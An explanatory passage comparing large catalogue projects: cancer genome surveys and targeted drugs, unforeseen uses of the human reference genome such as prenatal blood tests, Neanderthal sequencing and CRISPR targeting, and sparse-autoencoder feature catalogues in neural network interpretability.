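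Ley's group then found an *IDH1* mutation in its second leukemia genome. In 2009 biochemists discovered that the mutated enzyme makes an abnormal product, and later experiments showed that this product can keep cells from maturing. Companies developed drugs to block the mutated enzyme.

| Target | Mutation reported | First US approval | Result in the main trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF, melanoma | 2002 | Vemurafenib, 2011 | Tumors shrank substantially in 48% of patients, against 5% on chemotherapy |
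| IDH2, leukemia | 2010 | Enasidenib, 2017 | Complete remission in about 19% |
| IDH1, leukemia | 2009 | Ivosidenib, 2018 | Complete remission in about 22% |
| IDH1 or IDH2, slow-growing brain tumors | 2008 to 2009 | Vorasidenib, 2024 | Median of 27.7 months before the tumor grew or the patient died, against 11.1 on placebo |

Seven to 16 years is quick compared with the 30 it took to get from the cystic fibrosis gene to a drug for most patients. But knowing the mutation was not enough. Most melanomas became resistant to vemurafenib within a year, and the drug hardly worked in colon cancers with the same *BRAF* mutation. In 2012 René Bernards's group in Amsterdam silenced the genes for several hundred signaling enzymes in colon cancer cells to find out why the drug failed there. They found that when the drug blocks BRAF, these cells turn up another growth signal, EGFR. Doctors now give drugs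 against both. Weinberg had praised this kind of survey as a blend of old and new.

### How many patients benefit

In 2021 Alyson Haslam, Myung Kim and Vinay Prasad estimated how many Americans with advanced cancer could take a drug matched to a mutation in their tumor, and how many would respond.

| | 2006 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a genome-targeted drug | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Expected to respond | 2.7% | 7.0% |

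A response means that the tumor shrinks by a set amount, often only temporarily. Eligibility is higher in more recent studies. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, the share of tumors with a marker for an approved drug rose from about 9 percent in 2017 to 32 percent in 2022. In the British study of 10,478 genomes, about 55 percent of patients had a clinically relevant mutation, but that figure included mutations that only qualify a patient for a trial or predict that a drug will fail. Treatments matched to mutations often fail in trials. In NCI-MATCH, a large American trial that assigned drugs by mutation, 7 of 27 treatment groups met their goal.

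Tumor surveys did not produce all of this benefit either. Plutynski points out that regulators approved trastuzumab for breast cancer in 1998 and gefitinib for lung cancer in 2003, before the Atlas began. In melanoma, where *BRAF* drugs had been so successful, patients now usually do better if they start with drugs that block the body's restraints on immune cells. In a trial reported in 2021, 72 percent of patients with *BRAF* mutations who started with immune drugs were alive after two years, compared with 52 percent of those who started with *BRAF*-pathway drugs. The immune drugs came from laboratory research on how the body restrains immune cells.

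Golub was therefore right that surveys would lead to new kinds of drugs, and probably nobody would have guessed that *IDH1* was a target. But these drugs have so far done little for most patients with advanced cancer, and some of the best treatments came from the research Weinberg was defending.

### What happened to the small laboratories

The Atlas cost about $375 million over ten years. An average NIH grant was roughly $400,000 a year, so the same money would have paid for more than 90 small projects at a time, three or four times the number Weinberg mentioned. The Atlas's cost was still less than 1 percent of the National Cancer Institute's budget, and part of the money came from the genome institute and the 2009 economic stimulus. Young scientists were struggling, as Weinberg said, but before the Atlas had sequenced much, the average age at which they won a first major NIH grant had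 already risen from about 36 in 1980 to about 42. Flat NIH budgets after 2003 explain the shortage of grants better than tumor sequencing does.

Robison accepted that cancer funding was more or less zero-sum but still wanted genomics to get at least 10 percent of it. He thought genomics was mainly valuable for testing theories from laboratories like Weinberg's. For example, some genes that readily cause cancer in experiments are rarely mutated in patients.

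A large project might also determine what small laboratories study. Ratti and Stoeger, in *Large-Scale Biology*, reasoned that if the Atlas had set the agenda, research on the genes it discovered should have surged after its first results in 2008. They analyzed the literature on cancer genes up to 2018 and found no such surge. Biologists had discovered and studied most of the known cancer genes before the Atlas. This should have reassured Weinberg about the independence of small laboratories, but it is awkward for Golub, because a survey that identifies new genes can't do much good if few people study them. Yeast biologists had also kept to familiar genes after sequencing the whole yeast genome.

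### Was the Atlas data-driven?

Plutynski calls the Atlas "scaffolding" for later research, because its members had to collect data before they could know how to collect them properly. She argues that it was neither strictly hypothesis-driven nor a simple collection of facts. Ley's group used its first 24 leukemia genomes to calculate that it needed 200 to find 95 percent of the mutations that occur in at least 5 percent of patients. One of the lung cancer group's leaders said that it settled on 500 of each type largely because that was a round number that seemed doable.

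The Atlas's planners also relied on theory when they chose to sample tumors at first diagnosis. They supposed that the important mutations come early and stay. Researchers later learned that tumors keep changing as they spread and during treatment, and many now want several samples from each patient. So a data set that was comprehensive by the standards of 2006 was incomplete for anyone studying how cancers spread or resist treatment. Cheaper sequencing solves only part of this problem. Ley told Plutynski that his group spent far more on storing samples and following patients than on sequencing.

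*Big Data Biology* describes surveys as a way to narrow down a list of hypotheses. That description fits *BRAF* better than *IDH1*, because the list included no hypothesis about metabolism.

### Weinberg in 2014

Four years after the exchange, Weinberg (2014), in *Coming Full Circle*, gave a gloomier account that included his own side. When he was young, cancer researchers had masses of observations and no way to explain them. Between about 1980 and 2000, the discovery of cancer genes raised hopes that a few simple principles would explain the disease, and the large surveys followed. Mirzayans and Murray (2022), in *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, quote his remark that collecting big data sets became "an almost-addictive undertaking" and his conclusion that "we can't really assimilate and interpret most of the data that we accumulate".

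In 2010 he had complained that the data contained few ideas. He now also conceded that the simple ideas of the 1980s and 1990s had not been enough. He could hardly blame the surveys for that, because the tumors themselves were complex. Victor Velculescu of Johns Hopkins, one of the scientists behind the *IDH1* discovery, made this point in GBH's *Why the War on Cancer Hasn't Been Won* (2015), saying it may have been wishful thinking to expect cancer to be simple. But he added that the many damaged genes fall into a smaller number of pathways, some familiar and some new.

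The Atlas's final papers partly support him. In 2018 its researchers reported that 89 percent of tumors had a driver in at least one of ten signaling pathways. They chose those ten because laboratories had already worked out what the pathways do, and used the survey to find out how often each one breaks down and in which cancers.

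## Uses of the reference genome that nobody planned

Comparing tumors with a reference sequence was one of the planned uses of the human genome. In 1988 the National Research Council committee predicted that individual scientists would also find novel uses, "unforeseen at present", as they had with recombinant DNA, the technology for cutting and joining genes. Supporters of any large catalogue could make that prediction, and it could hardly turn out wrong, but scientists did find such uses. Most of them depend on using the reference to find where on a chromosome a short piece of DNA belongs.

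### How long a read has to be

The committee thought that "little information of biological value" could come from a collection of random reads of 200 to 600 letters. That was a fair judgment without a reference genome. A computer can now use the reference to find where a much shorter read came from, as long as the read matches the genome in only one place. The read doesn't have to contain part of a gene or anything else of interest.

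There are 4ᵏ possible sequences of k letters. A read can come from either strand of the DNA, so it might match at about 6 billion places. If the genome's letters were in random order, the expected number of chance matches would be 6 billion divided by 4ᵏ.

| Letters in the read | Possible sequences | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 million | 360 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 1.4 |
| 17 | 17 billion | 0.35 |
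| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 0.0055 |
| 25 | 1.1 quadrillion | 0.0000053 |

At 16 letters there are already more possible sequences than letters in the genome, and by 20 a chance match is rare.

Reads from real DNA are harder to place because the genome contains repeats. Fan, Blumenfeld and colleagues (2008), in *Noninvasive diagnosis of fetal aneuploidy by shotgun sequencing DNA from maternal blood*, made about 10 million reads of 25 letters from each blood sample. With one wrong letter allowed, only about half of the reads matched a single place in the genome. Chance matches should affect fewer than one such read in 2,000, so repeats and reading errors must account for nearly all of the reads that didn't.

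Once each sequencing read has a position on the reference genome, researchers can count how many reads came from each chromosome or gene. Even half of 10 million reads leaves plenty to count, so researchers can use a sequencing machine to measure quantities.

### Counting a fetus's chromosomes

Down syndrome usually results from a third copy of chromosome 21. Doctors used to test for it before birth either with indirect blood tests, which missed some cases and gave many false positives, or by taking fetal cells with a needle, which carries a small risk of miscarriage.

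A pregnant woman's blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells, some from the placenta, which usually has the same DNA as the fetus. In *Non-invasive prenatal diagnosis by massively parallel sequencing of maternal plasma DNA*, Lo (2012) recounts how his group discovered this in 1997. Other researchers had recently found tumor DNA in the blood of cancer patients, and Lo's group wondered whether a fetus might shed DNA too. They tested the blood of women carrying boys and found DNA from the Y chromosome.

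A laboratory can count chromosomes without separating the fetal DNA fragments from the mother's. The fetal share of the fragments, ε, is often about 10 percent. The mother has two copies of chromosome 21 and an affected fetus has three, so the average is 2(1 − ε) + 3ε, or 2 + ε. This is 1 + ε/2 times the usual two copies, so if 10 percent of the DNA is fetal, chromosome 21 is overrepresented by 5 percent.

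In the Stanford data, about 1.3 percent of the reads that matched only one place in the reference genome came from chromosome 21. Ten million such reads would normally include about 131,000 from this chromosome. If 10 percent of the DNA is fetal, a third copy in the fetus would add about 6,500. A count of 131,000 varies by chance by about its square root, 360, so the excess is 18 times the chance variation. About 275,000 reads would be enough to make it three times the chance variation. If the fetal share is only 5 percent, the excess is half as large, and the laboratory needs four times as many reads to reach the same ratio.

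In 2007, Lo's group and Stephen Quake's group at Stanford both proposed counting molecules with digital PCR, which tests for a chosen sequence in thousands of tiny separate reactions. Lo gives 7,680 as the number of reactions needed for a sample with 25 percent fetal DNA, and the same rule requires about 48,000 at 10 percent. In 2008 both groups switched to new sequencing machines that could read millions of fragments in one run. "You randomly sequence whatever is there," Christina Fan, the Stanford study's lead author, told Digitale (2008).

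The Stanford group tested 18 women. Nine were carrying a fetus with Down syndrome, and all nine had more chromosome 21 reads than any of the others. The study was small, and the women had given blood 15 to 30 minutes after a needle procedure that might have released extra fetal DNA, though the group saw no sign of this. The sequencing machines also read some chromosomes more readily than others, depending on how much G and C they contain. In *Sensitivity of Noninvasive Prenatal Detection of Fetal Aneuploidy from Maternal Plasma*, Fan and Quake (2010) corrected for this bias and found that only the number of reads then limited the test's sensitivity. Large clinical studies confirmed that the test works.

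Nearly all the fragments in this test come from noncoding DNA, and they are as useful for counting as fragments of genes. A laboratory with only a catalogue of coding sequence would have to throw away about 98 percent of its reads. Critics of the HGP had asked what most of the genome was for, but the test works whatever the answer is. It doesn't strictly need the whole sequence, however, since some companies count fragments from a few hundred chosen regions.

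Companies began selling the test in 2011, and about 2 million American women a year now take it, according to Wang's *Abnormal Results from Prenatal Blood Test Could Point to Cancer*. The test soon had another unplanned use. A few women had results that no living fetus could produce, with several chromosomes over- or underrepresented, and doctors noticed that some of these women had cancer. In 2019 Diana Bianchi of the NIH began studying such women. Colleagues at the National Cancer Institute thought the study was a "fishing expedition", she recalled in Scientific American's *A Prenatal Test of the Fetus Turns Up Cancers in Pregnant Mothers*. Of the first 107 participants, 52 had cancer, including 29 who had no symptoms. The participants were selected for their unusual results, so the test would find far less cancer in people chosen at random.

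### Sorting Neanderthal DNA from microbes

Svante Pääbo started looking for DNA in Egyptian mummies in the 1980s, before the HGP began, and his first major result on Neanderthals did not depend on the project. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Discoveries concerning the genomes of extinct hominins and human evolution* (2022), his group read 379 letters of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA in 1997. Mitochondrial DNA is a small separate genome that each cell holds in hundreds or thousands of copies. The group compared the Neanderthal sequence with sequences from 2,051 people and 59 chimpanzees and found that it fell outside the range of living humans. Only mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA, so it could not show whether living people had inherited other genes from Neanderthals.

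The rest of the Neanderthal genome was much harder to read, because most of the DNA in an old bone comes from microbes. Pääbo's group used three good bones for its draft genome, and even in these little more than 1 percent of the DNA was Neanderthal. The practical solution was to read all the DNA and sort it by computer. The first ancient DNA project to use one of the new sequencing machines produced 302,692 reads from a mammoth bone in 2005, according to *Ancient DNA studies*. From 2008 Pääbo's group made a billion Neanderthal reads of 30 to 70 letters each and compared them with the human and chimpanzee reference genomes. Reads that matched probably came from Neanderthals or from people who had handled the bones, and the group estimated this contamination at under 1 percent. The draft appeared in 2010 and showed that people outside Africa have inherited some Neanderthal DNA. The same year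 Pääbo's group identified a previously unknown kind of ancient human, the Denisovans, from the DNA in a finger bone.

False matches become a serious problem when researchers use a reference genome to pick out rare fragments like these. Suppose that 99 of every 100 fragments are microbial, that all are 25 letters long, and that the computer tolerates two wrong letters because old DNA is damaged. By the arithmetic above, each microbial fragment has about a 1.5 percent chance of matching the human genome somewhere, so the 99 would produce about 1.5 false matches for every real one. At 35 letters, false matches almost disappear. But DNA keeps breaking as it ages, so a minimum length excludes much of the DNA left in the oldest bones. *Quantifying and reducing spurious alignments for the analysis of ultra-short ancient DNA* looks for a safe minimum length by comparing ancient samples with modern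 human DNA that the researchers had broken into similarly short pieces.

Well-preserved bone can now yield a high-quality genome. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, drilled 14 milligrams from a bone fragment about 110,000 years old, and 73 percent of the DNA pieces longer than 35 letters matched a single place in the human reference. They read the genome 37 times over on average, but could determine only 1.85 billion letters after leaving out regions where they could not place reads reliably. They also found that this Neandertal man's parents were closely related and that he probably lived in a population of fewer than 50.

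### Measuring what cells do with their genes

The same kind of counting works for RNA. Researchers copy a cell's RNA into cDNA, break it up, read the fragments, and count how many come from each gene. A long message breaks into more fragments than a short one, so in 2008 Ali Mortazavi, Barbara Wold and their colleagues at the California Institute of Technology divided each count by the length of the message in thousands of letters and by the total number of reads in millions. If 600 of 20 million reads match a message 2,000 letters long, the result is 600 ÷ 2 ÷ 20, or 15. Unlike microarrays, which detect only the sequences placed on the slide, this method also detects RNA from places where nobody had expected any.

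Gene activity could be measured without the whole genome. In 1995, Victor Velculescu and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins were already counting messenger RNAs by reading nine bases from a fixed point in each one. Nine bases allow only 262,144 sequences, which is far too few to pinpoint a location in the genome but enough to tell most known messenger RNAs apart. A good cDNA catalogue would have served nearly as well as the reference genome for this purpose.

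Researchers need the noncoding sequence to find where proteins attach to DNA. They treat cells with formaldehyde, which glues proteins to the DNA they are touching, and break the DNA into pieces. They then use an antibody to pull out one kind of protein along with the pieces stuck to it. When they sequence these pieces, the reads cluster at the places in the genome where the protein was attached. In 2007 Wold's group and Richard Myers's group at Stanford used this method on a protein that keeps nerve-cell genes switched off in other tissues, and found it at 1,946 places in the human genome.

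Laboratories later adapted the method to other questions by changing how they select the DNA. To study how chromosomes fold, for example, they join pieces of DNA that touch in the cell and read both ends, which gives two positions in the genome. Fan and colleagues got a similar measurement without planning to. Most of the DNA fragments in their blood samples were about 169 letters long, roughly the length that winds around one spool of histones, and the ends of the fragments showed where the spools had been near the starts of genes.

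### Choosing where to cut

CRISPR gene editing uses the reference in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with a position and needs a short sequence there that occurs nowhere else in the genome. The RNA guide for Cas9, the most common cutting enzyme, matches 20 letters of DNA, and the enzyme also needs a pair of Gs just beyond them. An exact second match is unlikely, but Cas9 sometimes cuts where a few letters don't match. About 32,500 sequences differ from a given 20-letter sequence in three places or fewer, and a random sequence as long as the human genome would contain one of them next to the required Gs at about 11 sites.

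A search of one reference genome can miss some unintended cutting sites. In 2023 researchers in Boston reported that a DNA variant found mainly in people of African ancestry creates an extra cutting site for the guide that Casgevy uses to target the *BCL11A* switch. Many sickle-cell patients have African ancestry, but a search of the reference would not reveal this site because the reference has the other version of the variant.

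### Models trained on the sequence

Researchers have also used the sequence to train AI models. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, learned to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms. If changing a letter greatly lowers the probability the model assigns to a sequence, evolution has probably tended to remove such changes, and the change may be harmful. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes up to a million letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a certain type of cell. Researchers can change one letter and see which predictions change. Most of its training measurements came from counting sequencing reads along the human and mouse reference genomes.

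Critics question how well such models predict and how much they explain. Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, cites tests by Ziqi Tang and colleagues in which models pretrained on DNA did not substantially outperform machine learning methods from the previous decade. The results, first released in 2024, predate both Evo 2 and AlphaGenome. The results are more relevant to Evo 2, which also learns from raw sequence, than to AlphaGenome, which learns directly from measurements, as the older methods did. Orvieto designs competing models and admits that his own have brought only minor improvements on DNA.

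Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* raises a more basic difficulty. Enhancers, the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, can lie millions of letters from the genes they control. They act only when the right combination of proteins is present, and the folding that brings them to a gene differs even between two skin cells. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, says it is "embarrassing" that biologists don't know where all the enhancers are. She expects AlphaGenome to be useful, but points out that data are missing for most of the body's cell types and for how they change during development. More measurements could fill that gap, but they would not help with influences such as diet, which are not in the sequence.

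The article also says that knowing the whole sequence "hasn't helped much" in understanding the genome. That seems too harsh, because biologists learned much of what the article describes about enhancers and genome folding by mapping sequencing reads to the reference.

### How much was really unforeseen

The National Research Council committee expected better prenatal diagnosis, studies of human evolution, and sequencing cheap enough for "anyone who has a legitimate need for it".

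| Use | Foreseen by 1988? | What it needs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Prenatal blood test | The aim, but not the method | Enough sequence to tell the chromosomes apart |
| Neanderthal genome | A few biologists were already reading ancient DNA | Most of the sequence |
| Measuring gene activity | The aim | Mainly the genes |
| Locating proteins on DNA | The aim | The whole sequence |
| Choosing CRISPR targets | No | The whole sequence |
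| AI models | Only simple gene-finding programs | The whole sequence and the measurements placed on it |

Nobody foresaw gene editing with CRISPR. The committee or other biologists already had the goals behind most of the other uses, but they did not expect DNA sequencing to become cheap enough to replace other ways of measuring.

Much of the credit therefore belongs to the machines that appeared after the HGP. Sequencing a human genome cost about $9 million in July 2007 and about $10,000 four years later, according to the NIH genome institute. The most successful new method grew out of the kind of small project the HGP's critics wanted to protect. Two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, began that project in the 1990s to watch a single enzyme copying DNA.

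But the early machines that used this method read only about 25 to 35 letters at a time. Such short reads are very hard to assemble into a large genome from scratch, but easy to place on a genome that someone has already assembled. The HGP's reference therefore made short reads useful immediately, and most of the reference's unplanned uses came from cheap short reads. If the HGP had not made a reference, Celera or somebody else probably would have. By the end of 2009, a Chinese group had also assembled a draft of the giant panda's genome entirely from short reads.

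### Counting papers and dollars

In 2021 Alexander Gates, Albert-László Barabási and their colleagues tried to measure the HGP's influence in about 700,000 scientific papers published between 1900 and 2017. They found that biologists' interest in noncoding DNA had grown rapidly since the project, but that research on protein-coding genes remained very uneven. In 2017, 22 percent of papers about genes referred to 1 percent of genes. Only about a tenth of human proteins were targets of approved drugs. Research on yeast genes had also been uneven after a complete list of them became available.

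Counts like these show what biologists studied after the HGP, but not what they would have studied without it. They are also a poor measure of the uses described here, because a laboratory that runs prenatal tests may align billions of reads to the reference every week without publishing anything.

A much bolder economic estimate, and the best known, came from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization in Ohio. In 2011 it calculated that $3.8 billion of federal spending on the HGP had led to $796 billion of economic output by 2010. After adjusting for inflation, that was $141 for every dollar spent, and President Barack Obama cited a return of $140 in his 2013 State of the Union address. An update that year included later federal spending on genomics and put the return at $65 per dollar.

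Battelle calculated both figures by adding up the sales of genomics companies, the business they create for suppliers and the wages that their employees spend. Neither figure is a return in the ordinary sense, because sales are not profits and the same workers and money would have produced something else without a genomics industry. Battelle also credited the HGP with an industry that had begun before it and would have grown to some extent without it. A foundation set up by Life Technologies, which owned the sequencing-machine maker Applied Biosystems, paid for the study. Battelle's method cannot show whether the HGP repaid its cost, though it may well have done so many times over.

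### Whether another $3 billion would have done as well

The HGP's supporters can point to many surprises, but so can the defenders of small grants, whose examples cost far less than $3 billion. In 1987 a Japanese group sequencing a single bacterial gene noticed odd repeats next to it, which are now called CRISPR. In 2005 three groups searched public databases and found that the DNA between such repeats often came from viruses, a clue that the repeats were part of a bacterial immune system. PCR, which Pääbo needed for his first Neanderthal sequence, became practical because of a heat-resistant enzyme from a microbe that two biologists had collected in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s.

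Both lists contain only successes, as do Goodman's examples of discoveries made from data alone. Nobody has counted the small projects that led nowhere or the large catalogues that few people used, so it isn't possible to compare how many unexpected discoveries each kind of work produced per dollar.

The similarity of human genomes is a better argument for the reference than the number of unexpected uses. Two people's genomes are so similar that a read from either can usually be aligned to the same reference, as can a read from a Neanderthal. One laboratory's sequence could therefore serve every other laboratory, including those that had not yet thought of a use for it. A catalogue of something that differed greatly between people would have cost as much to make, and most of it would have applied only to the person it described.

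## What a complete catalogue of a neural network would list

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal parts, have begun to catalogue those parts, and some compare the work to the Human Genome Project. Joseph Bloom, who studied computational biology and has led an interpretability team at the UK AI Security Institute, made the comparison in a forum comment about sparse autoencoders, the tool used to make most of these catalogues. He wrote that the challenge of scaling them up "directly parallels bioinformatics / gene sequencing". Biologists had needed a joint project because the work was too expensive for any one group, and he suggested that interpretability researchers might unite around one too.

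The comparison also came up in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast episode with Eric Ho, the head of the interpretability company Goodfire. The host Roelof Botha said that biologists first read DNA and now edit it, and that Goodfire hoped to do the same with neural networks. Ho replied, "We think about that analogy a lot."

Bloom's comparison was about how the two efforts are paid for, and Botha's was about reading before editing. Neither claimed that a network contains anything as well defined as a letter of DNA. But according to the episode's introduction, Ho predicts that researchers will "fully decode neural nets by 2028". Nobody can check that forecast without knowing what a full list would contain.

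### Weights, neurons and features

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying them by numbers called weights and adding the results. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Its weights start out random, and nobody decides what any particular weight is for. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text, changes the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

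Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. One part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, whose output is the neuron's activation. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, counts 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 12,288 in each of 36 layers.

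Some complete lists of a network's parts already exist. Whoever trains a model has all its weights in a file, and anyone can download the file for an open model such as Qwen3-8B. Biologists in 1985 would have had to pay for every letter of DNA, but interpretability researchers start with the equivalent of the finished sequence. They can also record every activation while the model runs, which Ho considers a huge advantage over studying a brain. They still lack something like a gene catalogue, a list of the parts that have a recognizable function.

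Neurons were the obvious candidates, but many of them seemed to do several unrelated things. The most famous example, according to Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents a concept as a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap so that it can fit in more concepts than it has neurons.

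Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. If their activations are plotted as coordinates, each concept is an arrow, at 0, 120 or 240 degrees. The first concept gives the neurons activations of 1 and 0, the second −0.5 and 0.87, and the third −0.5 and −0.87. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later part of the network multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which the network can treat as absent. If the first two are present together, each scores only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when concepts rarely occur together. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would find that all three concepts affect it.

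Interpretability researchers call a pattern of activity across neurons a feature if it stands for something recognizable. If networks use superposition, which means representing more features than they have neurons, a catalogue should list features instead of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the design that Anthropic used. Suppose that x is the list of numbers inside the model at one token. The SAE first calculates a strength f for each feature on its list, and sets any negative strength to zero. It then multiplies each feature's pattern d by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant b, to get an approximate copy of x:

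x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

If every pattern has a length of 1, training makes the following total as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy it is.

Researchers don't tell the SAE which concepts to look for, so they need no hypothesis about what it will find. They do rely on a theory, as the planners of the HGP did. Their theory is that the model represents concepts as patterns that add together and uses only a few of them at a time. They also choose n, the length of the list, before training starts.

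The finished list identifies features by number, not name, and is usually far too long for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model some passages that activate a feature, mark the words where it is active, and ask what the marked words have in common. In an example from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which a model might label as idioms. To test a label, researchers give it to a language model with a mixture of new passages and ask which ones activate the feature.

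The test should catch labels that are too broad or too narrow. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many cases where the feature is inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, which may be a poor guide to its effect. EleutherAI examined one feature that was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and the labeling model could not find a pattern in them. The model produced a sensible label only after it received a list of the words that the feature makes more likely to come next, such as "she" and "her".

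### Catalogues from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and scored how well the explanations accounted for the neurons' activity. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI wrote that most of these neurons were not very interesting. It suggested that an explanation might fail because the neuron represents many concepts or because it represents a single concept that people have no word for, and it is hard to tell which from the scores alone.

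Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried features instead. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's activity at that layer. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, which a label alone could not show.

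Even the largest list was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. About 65 percent of the features on the list were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million active features.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and animals, and found that a concept's chance of having its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance passed 50 percent at a frequency of roughly one divided by the number of features in use. A list with 12 million features in use would therefore have about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. They expected to need about a billion such features to include a concept that appears once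 in a billion tokens. Biologists who sequenced cDNA had a similar problem with rare messenger RNAs, but they only had to read more copies, whereas Anthropic would need both more data and a longer list.

Labeling such lists soon became much cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Much of the saving came from a simpler way to test the labels. OpenAI's test had a language model estimate the feature's activation at every token, which took about 24,000 tokens of instructions and examples for every five passages. Asking only which passages activate the feature took fewer than 800. But the cheaper labels were often flawed. When EleutherAI had a language model write new sentences from the labels, the sentences failed to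 activate the feature for a significant fraction of them.

The newest catalogues cover whole families of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Researchers can choose between lists of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at three places in each layer. Four layers of each model also have lists of about a million. Google DeepMind (2025), which made the catalogue, called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory and said the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. But the team said in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given basic research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

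Alibaba followed in May with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, also hosts SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

| Year | Catalogue | Model | What it lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 307,200 neurons |
| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | About 1, 4 or 34 million features |
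| 2025 | *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3 in five sizes, every layer | About 16,000 to 1 million features per SAE |
| 2026 | *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models, every layer | About 32,000 to 128,000 features per SAE |
| 2026 | *Neuron Persona Library* | Qwen3-8B | 442,368 neurons |

### Is there a fixed list to complete?

Genome scientists knew beforehand that DNA has four letters and roughly how long the human genome is, so they could say at any time how much they had finished. Two laboratories reading the same DNA should also get the same sequence, and in the yeast project their sequences were almost identical.

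Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists, and the features change with that number. Anthropic's smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco. Two features replaced it in the next SAE, and the largest had 11. Researchers call this feature splitting. It might be harmless, like a larger-scale map showing the streets of a town that was only a dot before. But it raises the question of whether the entries would ever stop changing as the list grew.

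Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a "canonical" list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no entry breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two SAEs from the first *Gemma Scope*.

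One test of completeness added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that made the smaller SAE's copy of the model's activity more accurate had supplied something missing, while one that made the copy less accurate had duplicated something already there. The features that helped were mostly those whose patterns were unlike any in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE made noticeably larger errors wherever that phrase appeared.

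Missing entries need not be a serious problem, because the first gene catalogues were incomplete too. A test of whether features are atomic was more damaging. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature patterns of one of the first SAEs, to see whether it could build them from a shorter list of 2,304. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then showed a language model the components of 1,000 features and asked it to pick each original feature from five choices. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing.

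They attribute this to the penalty a sparse autoencoder (SAE) incurs for using many features at once. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six features, one for each color and each shape, can describe any combination, but every description uses two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, every description uses only one. A large SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by learning a "blue square" feature, even if the model itself represents color and shape separately.

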